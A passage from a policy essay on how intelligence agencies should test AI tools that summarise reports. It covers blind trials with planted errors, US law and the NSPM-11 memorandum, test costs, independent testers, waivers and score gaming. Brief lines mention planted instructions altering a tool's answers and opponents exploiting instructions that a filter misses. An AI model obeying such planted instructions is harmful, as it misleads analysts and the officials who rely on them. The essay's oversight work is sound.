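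Graders then mark all the finished assessments, presented in the same format, without knowing which analysts had the tool. They should also mark the tool's unedited drafts, since otherwise the agency can't tell whether its analysts improve on them. They count the key facts each assessment omits as well as its errors, because an analyst who began with the tool's draft may never have looked for Report C, which an analyst searching the files alone may have found.

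Testers also need to record how long analysts spend on each file, including time spent checking the tool's output. If analysts with the tool catch most of its errors but take as long as analysts without it, the agency has gained little.

The same design can compare ways of presenting an answer. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that a tool should show both the reasons for its output and its uncertainty. In their imagined example, an analyst sees that a program identified an enemy vehicle by its camouflage, and she distrusts the result because she knows the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles. They report no experiment testing this, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust. The agency could give explanations with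 half of the drafts and see whether the catch rate rises.

Counting errors measures only part of an analyst's work. Martin, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026, uses "sense-making" for the interpretation that customers delegate to an intelligence service. An analyst who asks a tool to interpret the reports delegates that work again. Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an earlier article in the same journal, lists what sense-making involves, including forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations and bringing dissent into the open. Part of Pfaff's evidence that AI cannot think is that a model will say so if asked, which is weak evidence, but the list is useful to testers. Graders can count the alternative explanations in each assessment. If testers give the same file to ten analysts, five of them with the tool, they can also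 see whether those five agree with one another more closely than the other five do. Closer agreement would be a bad sign if it came from copying the same draft.

### Limits on planting errors

Testers should not plant errors in live work. A false statement about Velmark could reach a minister or another agency before they withdrew it, and later reports might repeat it. The trial therefore needs old or invented files on a separate copy of the system, from which analysts cannot send anything out. The testers should mark every page as an exercise and list every planted error so they can delete them all afterwards. They should not invent accusations against real people, because an analyst may remember the accusation and forget where it came from.

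Analysts should agree to take part and know that some drafts contain deliberate errors, though not which ones. This warning will make them more careful, so the measured catch rate will probably be higher than in daily work. Deceiving them might give a more accurate rate once, but it would give them reason to suspect every later draft. Testers should show each analyst the planted errors as soon as the trial ends, partly to correct any false beliefs. Managers should receive only group results, because analysts would check trial drafts far more thoroughly than real ones if individual scores affected promotion.

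An agency should also postpone the trial in a crisis, when it needs its analysts elsewhere. Testers can study live work without planting errors by taking the random sample of answers that experts already check, finding the tool's real errors, and seeing which of them remained in finished reports. This takes longer, because if the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, experts must check about 100 answers to find five errors.

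### What senior officials do with AI-based intelligence

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how a finished report persuades someone to act or to wait. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers questioned 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using results from a fictitious AI classifier.

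The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more sceptically than they would other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and those who had it led the discussion. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

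Hughes and colleagues propose communicating uncertainty by simplifying the technical figures in stages. Analysts would see detailed measures such as error rates, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine those into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the report's probability terms and its statement of confidence. Busy readers need something this short, but combining the measures into one rating loses information, because two tools could receive the same rating even if only one of them fails in predictable ways.

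The study makes six recommendations:

- Write guidance on standard terms for the limits of AI, and on when a report must mention that AI contributed.
- Keep reports readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- Find out what training analysts need.
- Teach senior officials the basics of AI and how agencies check it.
- Offer short expert briefings before major decisions that rest on AI-based intelligence.
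- Create a formal accreditation programme for the AI systems that analysts use.

These are sensible, but the study did not measure whether analysts or officials could tell right AI results from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the officials' caution was excessive. It also recommends training officials "to build their trust" in such assessments, and predicts that they will ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. Greater trust helps only if the tool is reliable. An agency could test the training by giving officials both sound and faulty AI-based reports before and after the course. If they accept more of both afterwards, the course has made them more trusting without making them better at spotting faulty reports.

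## Who runs the tests, under what rules and at what cost

In the United States, Congress has made the head of each intelligence agency responsible for tracking how the agency's AI performs, and the White House has ordered common test methods. Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have published a maximum error rate for tools that combine reports.

### What American law requires

Section 6602 of the US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Public Law 119-60, requires the head of each agency to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI the agency buys or builds, including its efficacy, safety, fairness and trustworthiness. The section became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The section sets no minimum score, test method or schedule and does not require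 agencies to report their results to anyone, so an agency that surveyed its analysts once a year could probably argue that it had complied.

Other parts of section 6602 could make testing cheaper. By December 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse with little change. Each agency must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing their code and models. The chief information officer must also supply template contract terms on technical data rights. Testers need those rights because an agency will struggle to find out why a tool failed if it cannot see the tool's logs and settings.

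Section 6603 covers publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems, and extends the intelligence community's AI policies to them "to the greatest extent possible". It also requires the community's chief AI officer to set testing standards and benchmarks in proportion to risk. Its three examples are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, whose results are easier to check than a conclusion drawn from conflicting reports. The officer may add intelligence synthesis to the list but does not have to.

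The same section calls for standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test a model before they buy it. None of these standards has a deadline. Section 6604, by contrast, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first rules for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

### Memorandum 11 and its deadlines

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That fairly describes the new memorandum's tone, but the memorandum also contains testing requirements.

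The memorandum orders "rigorous" testing of AI across national security agencies and defines two of the qualities required. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. The memorandum sets no figure for either. Accuracy on ordinary requests would be evidence of reliability in this sense, and good results on tests with damaged or forged documents would be evidence of robustness.

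Its rule on suppliers is stricter. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that staff depend on unless the government knows and approves. This should end unannounced updates, but the memorandum doesn't define "materially". A supplier might consider a small change to a content filter immaterial even if it doubled the number of questions the tool declined. An agency could use the contract to require notice of any change to the model, its settings or its filters, and access to the old version while testers compare it with the new one.

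The memorandum also calls for a plan to increase computing power. If Congress provides the money, the plan should include an AI test range for national security uses. The memorandum does not name an operator for the range or list the tasks to be tested there. The table shows the documents that matter most for testing, which are due 90 and 120 days after the signing.

| Due in 2026 | Document | Responsible |
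|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| 3 September | Computing plan, including the test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and validating AI | Secretary of war, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence |
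| 3 October | Joint strategy for managing AI risk | The same three officials |

There appears to be no public confirmation that officials finished any of these on time. The October documents may be finished but unpublished, because officials only had to submit the test methods to the White House for review, and the memorandum provides for publication "where appropriate". The September policy on governance should be easier to find. The committee, one of the policy's two authors, started late because it had to be re-established, as Edwards (2026) reported on 15 June in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

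The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with unintentional "performance degradation", which would cover a fall in a tool's accuracy. But the term does not appear again in the public text. The instructions on incidents may be in a classified annex, which was also due by 3 September.

### What the Senate's 2027 bill would add

The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn Directive 203's standards for analysis into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarises this provision and 11 sections on AI. Section 703 is the most useful to testers. It would require the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review how agencies label information that AI has generated or changed. If those labels stayed with the text, testers could find the tool's sentences in a finished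 report and count how many were wrong. The section would also require guidance on AI agents.

Section 704 would open a test-bed at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to companies and academics for security research, including tests of models before release. Section 705 would have the Director of National Intelligence tell Congress about new uses of AI before agencies deploy them. These notices could include test results, but they would come too early to show how a tool performed in daily work.

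The bill's most extensive requirements concern targeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the National Intelligence Council to study how leading models could cause errors in intelligence that informs lethal strikes, identify where and why each error occurs, and propose ways to catch it. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to explain whether and how agencies tell users about a tool's limitations. An agency could apply the same analysis to a tool that summarises reports about a shipyard, but the bill does not require it. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2026, and its provisions could change before it becomes law.

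Britain appears to have no public equivalent of section 6602. Its central departments publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, with exceptions for national security. The AI Security Institute tests leading models, but its published work concentrates on dangerous capabilities and security. The Alan Turing Institute recommended an accreditation programme to GCHQ, but there seems to be no public sign of one.

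### Face recognition as a precedent

NIST has run a continuous government test of one kind of commercial AI, face recognition, since 2017. Developers from any country can submit software, though NIST limits how often. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. It publishes each product's error rates under the developer's name and adds new results as submissions arrive.

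Because NIST keeps the photographs and controls the procedure, it can also look for problems that developers have not reported. Its 2019 study of 189 programs from 99 developers found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another in some demographic groups as in others. A buyer could look up which programs had large differences.

Intelligence agencies could copy the private data, independent operator and regular publication of NIST's face recognition tests, at least among themselves. The scoring is harder to copy, because NIST usually knows whether two photographs show the same person, while experts may reasonably disagree about what three reports on Velmark show. Face recognition developers also give NIST a program it can run on its own machines, whereas the makers of the largest language models seldom give anyone else a copy. Even when a developer does submit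 a program, it may differ from the product that an agency buys.

NIST announced a broader scheme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the scheme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. That protects the test from contamination, but a model's grade does not cover an agency's document store, search or analysts. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, made an agreement with CAISI (now CAISSI) in March 2026. Their work could help an agency draw up a shortlist of models, but the agency would still need tests on its own kind of files to find out whether a model detects that a second-hand report contradicts a satellite image.

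### Testing on a classified network

A test question based on secret reports is usually as secret as the reports. Testers can't send it to the supplier, so an engineer who could fix the error may never see it. The agency can bring a copy of the model onto its own network, so section 6603's secure test environment would be useful. It can also write an unclassified test that reproduces each important failure. If the tool misses a report that uses a different name for a site, testers can invent a dossier that also uses two names for one site, check that the tool fails on it too, and send that to the supplier.

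Suppliers also limit what testers can see. Many won't share a model's weights, hidden reasoning or token probabilities, so the agency can measure what the model does but can't learn why. A company that resells someone else's model may add filters and instructions. Under a White House budget office memo from December 2025, agencies may ask such a company to disclose them. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), relying on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes contract templates the Pentagon issued in October to put the memo into practice. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. An intelligence agency should ask for the same disclosures anyway, since a hidden instruction to be brief could explain why a tool keeps leaving out caveats.

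On a closed network, the agency can usually decide when to install an update, which protects it from sudden changes. But approval may take months, and by then the public test results describe a newer model than the one its analysts have. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers quickly. Each new model needs its own test, so faster buying will increase the testers' work even if the number of tools stays the same.

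### How many expert hours it takes

Marking 500 answers takes about 250 expert hours if two people each spend 15 minutes on every answer. This estimate depends almost entirely on the time per answer.

| Minutes per answer, for each of two markers | Hours for one round of 500 | Hours for 12 rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 250 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 500 | 6,000 |

Fifteen minutes is more than enough to check a date but far too little to check a long summary. At two minutes per claim, a 40-claim summary takes 80 minutes, so two markers who each check 150 such summaries would spend 400 hours in total. The agency would need to check only a sample of the claims or use a model judge for the first pass.

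The next table estimates the hours needed to test the invented tool for a year, including work other than marking. A program can mark the 200 test questions on simple facts, but people must mark the other 300.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly marking by two experts | 300 answers × 2 × 15 minutes × 12 | 1,800 |
| Replacing a quarter of the questions every three months | 500 new questions × 2 hours | 1,000 |
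| Checking live answers each week | 100 answers × 15 minutes × 52 | 1,300 |
| Total | | 4,100 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, this is the work of a little over two full-time experts. If an hour cost $120 including overheads, the work would cost about $490,000. Writing the first 500 questions would add 1,000 hours. The estimate excludes software engineers, red teams and the time needed to settle disagreements.

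Whether testing is worth the time depends on how much people use the tool. At 2,000 answers a week, testing takes about 2.4 minutes of expert time per answer, which is easy to justify if each right answer saves an analyst 20 minutes. A tool that gives only 100 answers a week would need 47 minutes of testing per answer, more than the analysts would spend doing the work by hand.

Sharing would help small agencies most. If six agencies used the same system and split the work on the common questions and marking, each would need about 1,770 hours, including a weekly check of live answers that each must do itself because their documents differ. Staffing is an obstacle as well as money. The experts need security clearances and knowledge of the subject, and the people who can tell whether a draft on Velmark is wrong are often the ones who would otherwise be writing it.

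### Offices that grade their own purchases

Section 6602 makes the head of each agency responsible for evaluating tools that the same agency chose and paid for. The work may go to the office that bought the tool, whose staff know it best and will look foolish if it fails. Even without cheating, they can bias the result by looking harder for mistakes in the reference answers when the score is low than when it is high.

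The Pentagon has had a separate office for operational testing since 1983, when Congress created it because it did not want the people who buy weapons to be the only judges of whether the weapons worked. An intelligence agency could follow this example with a small test team that reports to the deputy director, has its own budget, and scores tools without knowing which supplier made them. The buying office should still see the results and be able to dispute a test question. Someone outside both offices should decide the dispute without knowing which answer the tool gave.

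An agency's inspector general, whose staff investigate the agency from within, could re-mark a sample of the answers once a year. A sample of fifty would probably be enough to reveal that a team had been marking too leniently, though not to measure the tool's accuracy precisely.

### Should agencies wait for the evidence?

CIA director John Ratcliffe argues that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as quoted in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), which describes the reorganisations under way at American agencies. Memorandum 11 says rivals are already deploying their own AI for intelligence work.

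Another argument for this position is that analysts make mistakes too, so a tool that is wrong 14 percent of the time could still improve on current practice for some tasks. Delay also harms people who are hard to count, such as those who needed a warning that nobody found in time. Real use reveals problems that test writers would not think of, and analysts who are refused an approved tool may use a worse one.

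Most people who want evidence first accept some risk, but they want to know roughly how large it is before others rely on the tool. A wrong statement in an intelligence report can persist after the tool that produced it is gone, because later reports cite it and readers remember it. Work habits are also hard to reverse. Once an office has reorganised around a tool and moved staff elsewhere, nobody is left to do the job by hand if the tool later tests badly. The strongest case for requiring evidence is about relying on a tool, and analysts can still experiment with one before that evidence exists.

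The agency could therefore compromise by allowing limited use and measuring the tool continuously. This works well for common errors. If the tool's accuracy falls by 3 points and the agency checks 100 answers a week, the cumulative-sum chart described earlier takes about 11 weeks to raise an alarm. In that time, a tool that gives 2,000 answers a week would produce 660 extra wrong answers, while a trial limited to 200 a week would produce 66.

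Weekly checks work badly for rare, serious errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that would reverse a conclusion, experts who check 100 answers a week have about a 37 percent chance of finding none in ten weeks. In the same period, a tool in full use, giving about 2,000 answers a week, would make about 20 such mistakes. Weekly checks also can't measure the accuracy of forecasts whose outcomes won't be known until next year, or reveal an attack that an opponent is saving for a crisis. The agency needs separate tests for these problems before it widens access.

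Limited use also has to stay limited. The DIA expanded ChatDIA within months of its small-scale launch, and if it had good results to justify this, it has not published them. A trial should have an end date, after which access closes unless the tool has met conditions that managers wrote down at the start. Access should not continue by default until someone proves that the tool is bad.

### Deciding in advance what a bad score does

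The agency should write its rules before the first test, because people who depend on a tool may call the test unfair if the tool does badly. The table gives example rules for the invented tool. The numbers are illustrative, and another agency might reasonably choose stricter or looser ones.

| Result | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| On conflicting reports, the lower end of the margin around the score is below 70 percent | Analysts stop using the tool for that task but keep it for others | Head of the test team |
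| An update lowers the score on unchanged questions and documents by more than chance can explain | Staff restore the earlier version within two days | Head of the test team |
| A planted instruction alters an answer that an analyst received, or the tool shows a report to someone without clearance | Staff switch the tool off immediately | Any duty officer |
| Testers have found the cause, and the tool has passed the tests it failed | Staff switch it on again | Deputy director of the agency |

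In this example, a junior officer can stop the tool, but only a senior one can restart it. An unnecessary stop wastes a few hours of work, while a tool that an opponent controls could do lasting damage. The last two rows involve no statistics because one confirmed attack is enough to stop the tool.

The wording of the first row determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the tool gets 75 percent of 150 questions on conflicting reports right. The margin of error is about 7 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 82 percent. The rule in the table would close the task, because the results don't show that the tool reaches 70 percent. A rule that closed the task only when the whole range fell below 70 would keep it open. Much of the argument about speed is over which of these rules to use. An agency could use the looser rule for finding leads and the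 stricter one for text that goes to ministers. More questions would narrow the range and make the choice less important.

At its actual score of 60 percent, either rule would take the invented tool off this task. About 200 requests a week would go back to the analysts, and the agency needs enough people to handle them. Restoring an earlier version also takes preparation. The supplier may have withdrawn that version, or the version may lack a security fix, so the contract should guarantee access for some months and staff should practise the switch on a test copy.

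Managers will sometimes want to overrule the test result, and in a crisis they may be right to. The Department of Homeland Security grants a broad power of this kind. Its revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026 and covers the department's intelligence offices, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and a waiver has to comply with the law and governmentwide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a rule that can be switched off in this way is not a rule. He objects that there is no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

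Memorandum 11 has a better model for exceptions, although its waivers are for contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Each waiver lasts at most a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. For a tool that has failed a test, a 30-day exception would be more sensible than a year-long one. The agency could report each exception to its inspector general and keep measuring the tool while the exception lasts.

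### Scores as targets, and secret scores

A score becomes less informative once someone's bonus or contract depends on it. Suppose the office responsible for the invented tool persuades the testers to drop 30 of the tool's 70 failures on the grounds that the questions were badly worded. The score rises from 86 percent (430 out of 500) to 91.5 percent (430 out of 470), although the tool has not changed. Some of those 30 questions may well have been badly worded, but nobody checked the 430 questions the tool passed for the same problem.

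Staff can raise the score in many other ways, such as tuning the tool's instructions to the test, relabeling difficult requests as outside its purpose, or having it decline anything doubtful. A target for the number of analysts using the tool creates a different problem by giving managers a reason not to restrict its use for a task.

The agency can make the test harder to game by hiding some questions from everyone who benefits from a good result, and by comparing the test score with the weekly check of live answers. If the test score climbs from 86 to 92 percent over a year while live accuracy stays at 86 percent, staff have probably been improving the score without improving the tool. Paying suppliers for fixing confirmed errors instead of for reaching a target score also helps.

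These checks depend on people seeing the results, but agencies have good reasons to keep the results secret. An opponent could learn from a published list of the tool's weaknesses which language to write a forgery in or which instruction the filter misses. Even a single figure could help an opponent if it showed that an attack was worth repeating.

Secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. If a vendor says its tool passed a classified test, another agency may be unable to learn what the test covered. Mistakes in the method also last longer when a test is secret. Outside researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks because they could examine the questions. If 8 percent of a secret test's reference answers are wrong, the errors may go uncorrected for years.

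An agency could publish its method, the number of questions, the date of the last test and the name of the office that ran it. It could send the full scores, the failures and every exception that a manager granted to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members and staff have clearances. Congress could require this by adding a yearly report to section 6602. The report should have a fixed format so that an agency could not quietly drop a measure in a year when its results got worse.
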